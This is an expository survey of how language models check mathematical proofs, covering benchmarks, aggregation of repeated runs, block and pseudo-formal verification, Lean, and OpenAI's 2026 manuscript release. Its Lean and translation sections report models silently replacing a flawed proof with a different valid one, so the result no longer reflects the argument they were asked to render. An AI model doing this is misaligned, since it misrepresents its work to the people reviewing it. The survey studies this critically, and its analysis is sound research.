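VerifierBench, released in July 2026, is the proof-checking half of *AdvancedMathBench*. It contains 888 machine-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training marked two kinds of error. A *fatal error* breaks the whole argument, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence. A *recoverable error* is a local slip, such as a wrong sign, that a small correction would fix.

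The researchers rejected first-error labels because long proofs often contain a harmless error before the serious one. One proof in the collection tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. Step 5 uses a curvature formula with the wrong sign convention, but this doesn't invalidate the argument because the curvature is constant either way. Step 9 does invalidate it, because the proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists.

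Under a first-error rule, the correct answer would be step 5. A checker would get full marks for noticing the sign error even if it missed the gap, and no marks if it reported only the gap. The VerifierBench experts therefore recorded the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it.

However, this distinction doesn't affect the verdict, because the scoring instructions count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A checker that detects a slip in notation but reasonably accepts the proof is therefore marked as having missed an invalid proof.

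VerifierBench is also harder than a random sample of proofs would be, because the researchers had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and discarded those it judged consistently. This filtering contributed to a gap in the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which both groups tested. Its balanced F1 for verdicts on whole proofs was 83.7 on Hard2Verify and 55.0 on VerifierBench. More advanced mathematics and different instructions probably account for some of the gap.

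### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A checker can correctly reject an invalid proof but cite a mistake that isn't there. VerifierBench uses a second model to detect this by comparing each checker's explanation with the experts' notes. This grader agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table's first three columns of figures depend only on the checker's verdict, and the last also depends on its explanation.

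| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs detected (%) | F1, verdict alone | F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The best score when reasons were graded was 65.1, and even that came from generous scoring. A rejection earns full credit if its reasons match the experts' notes exactly, 0.75 if it finds the main error but misses others or adds minor false ones, and 0.5 if its reasons match poorly. A checker that rejected every invalid proof for bad reasons would still score 50% on detection.

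Dividing the detection score with reasons by the score without them gives the average credit for each correct rejection. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, it is 55.1 ÷ 73.3, or 0.75. On the scoring scale, that average means about as many of its rejections matched the experts poorly as matched them exactly. For Claude Opus 4.8, it is 35.0 ÷ 37.9, or 0.92. Claude rejected far fewer invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its explanation was more likely to be right. This matters if a model or a person will use the criticism to revise the proof.

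### Lenient and strict checkers

Claude Opus 4.8 judges proofs more leniently than GPT-5.5-xhigh. Claude accepts 96.4% of valid proofs but detects only 37.9% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9% and detects 73.3%. If half the proofs are invalid, 39% of the proofs Claude accepts are invalid, compared with 25% of those GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts. If only one proof in ten is invalid, about 54% of Claude's rejections are correct, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's.

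When the researchers sorted GPT-5.5-xhigh's errors by cause, they attributed 94 of its 95 wrong rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as mistakes. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, most of which contained a faulty inference or an incomplete argument. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrongly rejected only 17 proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

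Training can change how strict a checker is. The researchers trained Intern-S2 by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs, adding one change at a time. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Version | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for the right reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 |
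| More expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

The extra labels made the model reject too many valid proofs, because most of the difficult proofs chosen for labelling were faulty. To balance the data, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had judged correct. Acceptance of valid proofs rose by nearly 25 points, while error detection fell by about 3 points.

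The final system's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh doesn't show that it understands proofs better. It was trained on the same kind of expert labels that determine its score, so it could have learned how much detail those experts expect. It also normally has a reference solution, which models tested on the full VerifierBench don't have. The test set has only 94 proofs, so a difference of a few points amounts to only a few proofs.

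### Running a checker several times

The last training stage uses pessimistic aggregation, which runs a checker several times and rejects a proof if any run reports an error. Suppose one run detects a flaw 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound proofs. If the runs are independent, at least one of n runs detects a flaw with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ and raises a false alarm on a sound proof with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

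| Runs | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 56 |
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 75 |
| 4 | 87 | 19 | 84 |
| 8 | 98 | 34 | 79 |

The first few runs add far more detections than false alarms. Eight runs catch nearly every flaw, and the extra runs mostly add false alarms. A majority vote works badly because requiring at least five of the eight runs to find an error lowers the detection rate to 17%, less than half that of a single run.

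Majority voting did little for real checkers either. Pandit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from combining up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B, but having the same model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) instead adjusts a checker's internal activations to make it stricter or more lenient. On Hard2Verify, this scored 2.2 points higher than a majority vote of eight, with about a seventh of the computation.

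In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for pessimistic aggregation by changing what each run examines. Their progressive version first checks the whole proof. If the proof passes, further runs concentrate on each half, then on each quarter. Checking stops as soon as a round finds an error, so obvious mistakes take few checks to catch, and a proof that passes all three rounds gets at most seven.

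On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by experts, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and detected about 66% of the incorrect ones, judging by its balanced F1 of 76.8. With the same model, the progressive method accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and detected 81.6% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced F1 of 83.3.

Some of the proofs that were labelled correct but rejected by the method may have been mislabelled. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of these rejections. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the checker, 8 of 10 identified a critical error that the annotators had missed. With GPT-5, 9 of 20 did, and another 9 pointed to minor errors. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were baseless. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method. But if they are right, existing labels overstate the false-alarm rate of strong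 checkers and give a fairly accurate rate for weak ones.

Runs of the same model are not independent, so the table above overstates both detection and false alarms. For example, one pass of the trained VerifierBench checker detected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. If passes were independent, eight of them would have detected practically all the invalid proofs and accepted only 19% of the valid ones. The eight actual passes detected 85.0% and accepted 79.4%.

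The runs use the same model and instructions, and differ only in the random choice of words. If the model hasn't learned that a theorem requires a certain condition, it will probably fail to notice that the condition is missing on every run. Suppose it catches half of all flaws 80% of the time and never detects the other half. A single run then detects 40% of flaws, but eight runs together detect only about 50%. False alarms also repeat. If the model rejects a sound proof because of a consistent error, it will reject that proof on most runs, while it will accept other sound proofs every time.

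*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad-level proofs. The small models' balanced accuracy was at most about 10 points lower, mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They also changed their verdicts more often when asked again. Varying the instructions makes repeated runs less alike.

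The small models missed errors in two typical ways. Sometimes they repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and accepted the proof. At other times they supplied a missing argument themselves, then accepted the proof as if it had contained that argument. In one remedy, the researchers use this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

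With the strictest set of instructions, gpt-oss-120B identified the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Twelve different sets together caught all but a few of the errors, but some of these sets led it to wrongly reject up to 37% of correct proofs. For practical use, Naik and colleagues chose to run the model twelve times, using eight different sets of instructions, and accept a proof if at least eight runs accept it. This threshold is stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than pessimistic aggregation. This procedure raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

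### A model's own proofs and another model's

A model is an especially risky checker of its own proofs, since it may still have the misunderstanding that caused the error. Pandit and colleagues found signs of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 92.9% of the sound steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so those errors may have been subtle. All three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors easiest to catch.

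Starting a new conversation isn't enough to make a check independent. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that at first used the same model, in separate calls, to write and check proofs. The checker couldn't see the writer's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws, so the developers made the checking stage more independent.

*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested criticism across models on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so repeating the check gives little information about which accepted proofs are doubtful. Unanimity doesn't prove that the verdicts were wrong, since a perfect prover would also accept all its proofs.

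Criticism from another model was more informative. Given a random correct proof and a random incorrect one, the other model's critiques rate the correct one higher about 85–90% of the time. The researchers used this to choose between two proofs of each theorem, produced by the same system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash wrote eight critiques of the Pro proof. If more than half judged it correct, the system submitted the Pro proof, and otherwise it submitted the Flash proof.

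Separately, the two versions solved 54.0% and 55.0% of the problems. Choosing between them solved 71.0%, or 213 problems. The maximum was 217, the number of problems with at least one correct proof. These figures imply that both proofs were correct for 110 problems and only one was correct for 107. The critiques led to the right choice on 103 of those 107.

That result depends on an automatic grader, another Gemini model that judges whether a proof is correct by comparing it with the published one. Paparas and colleagues report that the grader was over 90% accurate on 100 human-labelled proofs. They call these proofs held out, but they also describe tuning the grader's instructions on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, which appear to be the same 100. The provers, critics and grader all come from the same family of models, so they may share biases that make the critics look more accurate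 than they are. The 16-point gain is probably too large for shared biases alone to explain.

Tests of newer provers have a similar problem. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) scores proofs by models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with a majority vote of three automatic verdicts, then scores some of the same proofs again with Claude Opus 4.8. Regrading can show whether the ranking of the provers depends on the grader, but it is weaker evidence that the accepted proofs are valid, since Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench.

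### Strict checking of research proofs

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tried to make a checking agent justify each step it accepts. The agent splits a proof into small deductions and rewrites each one in more detail, following the original reasoning. It also lists what each deduction takes from earlier in the proof, from outside literature and from elementary background knowledge.

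The agent marks a step as verified only if its derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step as flawed only if it can identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, and then it rechecks that flaw. All other steps stay open. The agent accepts the proof once every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five consecutive rounds.

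Sun tested this on 21 machine-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, a set of research problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the valid ones. GPT-5.4, judging each proof as a whole, correctly rejected 7.7 and correctly accepted 8.3 on average over three trials. Because the test included only 10 invalid proofs, the agent's true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

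A simpler method, which checked the proofs one sentence at a time without the lists of sources, also judged 18 of the 21 correctly, rejecting 9 invalid proofs and accepting 9 valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single request to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussion of the challenge, which is plausible but unproven. The experiment therefore supports checking proofs in small pieces, but it gives little evidence that the more elaborate record-keeping improves accuracy.

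The agent's three wrong rejections all came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. Two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, and the agent objected that these entries can be zero. Specialists accepted the step because they know that the matrices used in this area normally have positive diagonals. A referee could reasonably ask for that assumption to be stated, but the verdict "invalid" would be misleading. The checker would be more useful to readers if it reported missing assumptions separately from errors.

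### Whether checking is easier than solving

People often assume that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Pandit and colleagues compared the two by having each of the three models in Hard2Verify check its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a checker can be weaker than the model whose work it checks.

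The comparison sets a low bar, however, because a checker that accepts every step matches the writer's score. To beat the writer, a checker only has to flag more faulty steps than sound ones. Doing so is evidence of some ability to check, but it doesn't show that checking is easy or that the checker would catch most errors.

VerifierBench shares 31 doctoral-level problems with the proof-writing half of *AdvancedMathBench*, which makes it possible to compare how well models write proofs with how well they check them. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between the two skills was only 0.21 when the researchers measured checking by balanced F1 with reasons. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of 0.78 with detecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Better provers thus tended to be stricter, catching more errors but also rejecting more valid proofs.

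A model's skill at writing proofs can differ widely from its skill at checking them. GPT-5.5-xhigh had the highest proof-writing score on these problems, 62.1, but as a checker it accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 36.0 at writing and had the best checking score, 68.1. With 91 proofs to check, the exact ranking is uncertain, but choosing the best prover as the checker would have been a mistake here.

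A model can also miss kinds of errors that it rarely makes itself. Only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step, but 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted had them.

The reverse also happens. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. The models often made an invalid inference within a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. A checker might therefore catch more errors if it received each inference separately, with the premises that inference depends on.

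## Splitting a proof into blocks with stated premises

Most steps in a proof rely on only a few of the statements before them. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models find more errors when shown only the statements each step relies on. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the steps that use it turns the chain of steps into a graph.

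### Checking a step against its premises

The method has three stages.

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. The model checks each step for mathematical errors by looking at the step alone, then checks whether it is consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the arrows. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises failed, the program labels it an *accumulation error*.

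Step 4 of the earlier solution to the problem about 84 is an accumulation error because it correctly adds the wrong numbers chosen in step 3. With this label, we don't have to call the step either sound or faulty.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways to find the premises of a reasoning step. In the first, the model names all the premises at once. In the second, it decides separately whether each earlier step is a premise. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 93.7% of the premises with the first method, and 89.4% of the steps it named were premises. With the second method, it found 99.0% of the premises, but only 75.3% of the steps it named were premises, because it often included steps that mattered only indirectly. The second method also requires far more model calls on long chains. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one because it can make a sound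 step look unsupported.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated the test solutions, and OpenAI's o1-preview labelled their premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The table gives the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong answers.

| Model and text provided | Sound steps | Wrong steps | Accumulation errors |
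|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points, with results for individual models and problem sets ranging from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17. The largest gains in the table are on accumulation errors, which the program detects largely by checking whether a premise failed. A model reading the whole chain must instead detect that a valid step depends on an earlier mistake. The method also replaces a single question that has four possible answers with two narrower questions, so shorter context may not explain all of the gain on wrong steps.

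False alarms increased too. On correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o accepted 98.6% of the steps with the full context and 91.8% with only the premises. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. The graph can make this worse, because when one step is wrongly flagged, every step that depends on it is labeled an accumulation error.

### How much context to provide

A checker can also work through a solution in blocks without looking for the minimal premises. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each paragraph as a block and checks it against all the earlier paragraphs that have passed, stopping at the first failure. On the competition problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored a balanced F1 of 75.2 with this method and 60.7 when it read the whole solution at once. The premise method scored 66.5, according to figures its developers published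 in a reply to reviewers.

The paragraph method located more errors than the premise method and accepted more of the sound solutions. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting premises reliably from ordinary prose. Providing all the earlier text adds some irrelevant material but can't leave out a premise.

A narrow context works very well when the dependencies are certain. Fang and colleagues tested this on triangles of numbers, in which each number below the top row is the sum of two neighbours in the row above. A triangle that starts with eight numbers contains 28 additions. A program changed one digit in about half the triangles. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately.

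Stopping at the first failure leaves the rest of the solution unchecked. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a way to continue by judging each later step using only the claims already found sound.

### Pseudo-formal proofs

Both methods keep the original wording, which may leave a premise vague or an assumption unstated. Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford first rewrite the proof in a format called Pseudo-Formalization, which borrows the structure of proofs in formal languages such as Lean but keeps ordinary mathematical prose. A language model, rather than a program, then checks the rewritten proof. The check doesn't guarantee correctness, but it works in areas of mathematics that formal libraries don't yet cover.

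A pseudo-formal proof consists of modules, each with premises P, a conclusion c and a proof π of c. Two kinds of link connect the modules.

- A *dependency* link runs from a module to each module whose conclusion its proof uses. These links must not form a circle, or a claim could end up supporting itself.
- A *scope* link shows where a module inherits its assumptions. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in that section can use S without defining it again. Each module inherits from at most one parent, which prevents it from combining conflicting assumptions.

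A module can use its own premises and those of its parent, its parent's parent and so on. If each module's proof establishes its conclusion from these premises and the conclusions of the modules it uses, the main theorem follows, because there are no circular dependencies. The checker must also confirm that a lemma's conditions hold wherever a proof uses it. A lemma proved for even numbers can't support a claim about odd ones. *FaithSieve* (2026) tracks assumptions similarly, in a tree where each node records the current assumptions and goal. When a proof considers even and odd values of m separately, each case gets its own branch.

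Barkallah and colleagues prove that each check can stay short even when the proof is long. If no part of a module is longer than L and scopes nest at most D deep, a proof with n modules needs n checks, each with a context no longer than a constant times L(L + D + 1), regardless of n. The theorem limits how much the checker has to read but doesn't show that its verdicts are right, and it assumes that someone has already divided the proof into short modules.

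### From the original proof to a verdict

The full procedure has four stages, all of which use an ordinary language model without special training.

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair, strengthen or add to it. In the competition tests, a separate call compares each module with the original, and the model rewrites the proof if any module differs in meaning. After three attempts, the procedure continues even if differences remain.
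2. **Block verification.** The model checks one module at a time. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of the results the proof uses, which it assumes are true.
3. **Calibration.** Another call compares the reported errors with the original proof, discards those that the translation caused, and applies a chosen standard of strictness. An author preparing a paper might want to hear about every small slip, while someone screening many proofs might want only serious errors.
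4. **Parallel runs.** The procedure runs several times, with pessimistic aggregation of the verdicts.

Barkallah and colleagues show how this works on a faulty solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemma 4.2 of the solution states that a set of numbers, S, can't contain both d and −d. The proof of Lemma 5.1 then uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign.

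The second claim is much stronger. The set {1, −2}, for example, contains no number together with its negative, but its elements have opposite signs. A reader of the full solution could easily mistake the stronger claim for a restatement of the earlier one. The module for Lemma 5.1 puts the exact statement of the earlier result beside the proof that uses it. The checker rejected the module because the proof didn't match that statement, and it could do so without rereading the rest of the solution.

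### Results on competition proofs and published papers

The researchers first tested the method on the 200 competition solutions in Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini at every stage. They compared it with a plain critic, where the same model reads the whole solution and labels each step. After eight runs, both methods had found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the block method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution.

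The advantage was less clear for verdicts on whole solutions. The block method detected far more faulty solutions, but its precision was not consistently higher. Fewer false flags improve these verdicts only if some sound solutions end up with no flags at all.

For a test closer to refereeing, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 mathematics papers posted between 2023 and 2025. They searched authors' revision notes for corrections to a lemma, theorem or proposition, then gave the checkers the uncorrected version. The errors vary in seriousness. One author had corrected a calculation without affecting the main results, while another no longer knew whether the main result was true.

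The block method found more of these errors than the plain critic and raised fewer unmatched flags. But even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors and raised several unmatched flags per paper. Some of those flags may be correct.

The detection rates could also be too high, because the researchers counted a flag as a match if it was on the right theorem or any part of its proof, regardless of its explanation. On a subset of 35 papers, the block method's lead grew when they required the flag to be on the same theorem or lemma that the author named. The method also led on those papers with a smaller and a larger GPT-5.4 model.

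Eight runs of the block method on all of Hard2Verify cost $264, compared with $30 for the plain critic. On the research papers, each run cost about 97 cents per paper, compared with 9 cents for the critic. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of runs therefore gives the block method nine or ten times the budget. Barkallah and colleagues say that extra runs of the critic can't make up the difference, because they also add false alarms.

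### Refereed research proofs

The revision notes mostly locate errors without explaining them. For more detailed labels, Barkallah and colleagues used referee reports from a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, in which four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. At least two specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They often found that a solution handled routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

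Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs each had many errors. From the rest, they kept only the proofs that the referees had unanimously rated either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. The resulting FirstProofGradingBench has 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, with 24 errors in total. Abouzaid is an author of both papers.

Because these proofs are harder, the researchers used GPT-5.5 and let it search the web. They told both the plain critic and the block checker to look up definitions, compare the conditions of each cited theorem with the situation in the proof, and search for counterexamples. A separate check tested whether the solution proved the original problem or only a weaker version.

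| Method, one run | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain critic | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Block verification | 0.66 | 0.77 |

At these rates, the two methods found about 13 and 16 of the 24 errors. A difference of three errors is encouraging but could easily change with another set of proofs. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often either method would reject a correct proof.

The researchers used another GPT-5.5 call to judge whether each reported error matched one the referees had found. They checked eight of the matches credited to the block method and agreed with six. If a quarter of all its matches were wrong, the block method's detection rate would be about 0.50. They didn't check the critic's matches in the same way, so the critic's rate might also fall. The precision figures could be too low if the referees missed any errors.

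More labels of this kind may become available. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a third First Proof batch with published referee reports, but warns against pooling that batch's results with the second's because the problems and scoring both changed.

### Why more runs barely helped

Running the plain critic more times on the refereed proofs barely changed its detection rate. If the runs had been independent, three of them would have caught about 90% of the errors.

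Barkallah and colleagues don't give a reason. A likely one is the repeated blind spots described in the previous section. For example, the critic may fail on every run to notice that a cited theorem applies to a different kind of object. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort may also vary less between runs than the smaller model used in the other tests.

The block method's detection rate rose from 0.66 to 0.71, which means it caught only about one more error. Most of its misses were therefore systematic too. To save money, the researchers translated each of these proofs once and reused the translation for every run. If the translation had hidden an error, no number of block checks would have found it. In the Hard2Verify and arXiv tests, each run used a fresh translation.

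### Which parts of the method matter

Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and tested each version on Hard2Verify to find out where the improvement came from. Every change made the results worse, but by very different amounts.

- **No faithfulness check.** Results were slightly worse, at about three-quarters of the cost.
- **No block checks.** A single call that read the original and the rewritten proof together still did better than the plain critic.
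- **No calibration.** When every error reported by the block checks counted as real, results fell below those of the plain critic.
- **One original step per call, with the whole solution as context.** The model raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the detection rate of a single call to the plain critic.
- **One original step per call, with only the problem as context.** This gave the worst results of all.

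The last two versions show that splitting a proof into pieces isn't enough. A checker given a single step can't see the premises that step depends on, and if it is also given the whole solution, it still has to find them. Sun's experiment left it unclear whether recording each step's sources helps beyond the benefit of checking small pieces. The Hard2Verify results are better evidence that it does, since rewriting the proof with explicit premises helped even when the blocks weren't checked separately.

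They also show that checking blocks in isolation produces many objections that are dropped after a comparison with the original. In this test, the calibration stage read the complete solution, graded each step again and could add errors that the block checks had missed. Some of the method's success may therefore come from this second reading. In the version for refereed proofs, calibration couldn't add errors, and it could dismiss one only by quoting a passage from the original that supplied the missing reasoning.

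### When the translation changes the proof

The main risk is that the rewritten proof differs from the original. The block check will probably flag any error the translation introduces, and the calibration step can discard that flag by checking the original. But if the translation repairs an error in the original, the block check is run on a sound argument and the error goes undetected.

In the olympiad solution, for example, the translator might have changed Lemma 4.2 to say that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. Lemma 5.1 would then pass. The checker could still reject Lemma 4.2, because its proof doesn't support the stronger statement, but it would report the error in the wrong place. If the translator also added a valid argument for the stronger statement, the error would disappear.

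Language models are prone to such repairs. Naik and colleagues found that small models supplied a missing argument and then accepted the proof. Barkallah and colleagues therefore made the instructions stricter for the refereed proofs. If the original asserts a claim without proving it, the translation must leave the proof empty. A further check compares the two full texts for missing definitions, altered conditions and lost citations. The same model does the translation and applies these safeguards, so it may make the same mistakes in both. In this version, the safeguards are the only protection against a hidden repair, because calibration can't add errors.

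Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs directly in pseudo-formal style, so that no translation is needed. The model would then also choose the modules, and the definition does not prevent it from putting an entire difficult argument into one. A checker would have to reject modules that are too long or that assert the hardest step without proof. The First Proof referees noticed the same kind of unproved assertion in ordinary prose.

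## Proofs checked by computer, in OpenAI's 2026 mathematics manuscripts

The modules of a pseudo-formal proof are written in ordinary prose, so a language model has to judge whether each one is valid. A proof assistant is a program that makes this check mechanical. It reads definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every inference obeys the rules of its logic. OpenAI uses a proof assistant called Lean.

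### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with the statement on the first line and the proof on the second.

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
```

The first line introduces three natural numbers, names the assumptions a < b and b < c h1 and h2, respectively, and states the conclusion a < c. The second line applies a theorem from Lean's library, which says that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Lean matches h1 and h2 to the theorem's two conditions and confirms that the result is a < c. If the proof listed h2 before h1, Lean would reject it, because the conditions would fit only if c and a were the same number.

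The library theorem has its own proof, which also goes back to definitions and axioms. Lean checks every step of a long proof in the same way, however fluent or obscure it is. But Lean also lets a writer fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or assume an extra axiom. The usual standard of success forbids both, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026).

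When a proof meets that standard, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, barring a bug in Lean. A rejection is much less informative, because Lean will reject a sound argument if it leaves out a detail any mathematician could supply.

### Two things a Lean proof leaves open

The formal statement may differ from the claim in the paper. The earlier problem asked for the smallest sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. Lean would accept a proof that 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 and 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, but that shows only that a sum of 14 is possible. The formal statement would also have to include the claim that no smaller sum is possible. Lean's definitions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a paper. For natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0.

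Someone has to compare the formal statement with the paper's, but this is much less work than refereeing the proof because it requires reading only the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a false proof of this fact into Lean. The false proof claims that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative, but at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(x) is 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof instead. Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument is still wrong.

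In a second test, the model replaced a sound written proof with a shorter one. Both substitutions occurred because such systems revise their Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and Lean doesn't check whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can pass only by finding a different one.

The previous section described the same kind of hidden repair in pseudo-formal proofs. In Lean, a hidden repair is harmless if a reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a referee, a student or anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the paper.

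### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, where a family can include several proofs of a result along with its consequences. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

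The number of problems attempted matters because, if most of the proofs are wrong, even a checker that misses few of them can accept a large number relative to the good ones. Suppose the model had solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and written a wrong proof for each of the rest. A checker that accepted every good proof and only 2% of the bad ones would let through 74 wrong proofs, about a fifth of all those it accepted. The real figures are unknown, and the model may have given up on many problems without claiming a proof. But the example shows why mathematicians trust the formalized results more than the others.

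Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked for formalized results in thirty number theory manuscripts. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. As Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing one outdated citation.

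Accounts differ on who found the problems. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found them. A second report by Infobae, citing the magazine *Scientific American*, says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. Both accounts could be true if the experts worked on the audit or alerted the company. It is unclear whether a person, a language model or an attempt at formalization revealed the wrong sign.

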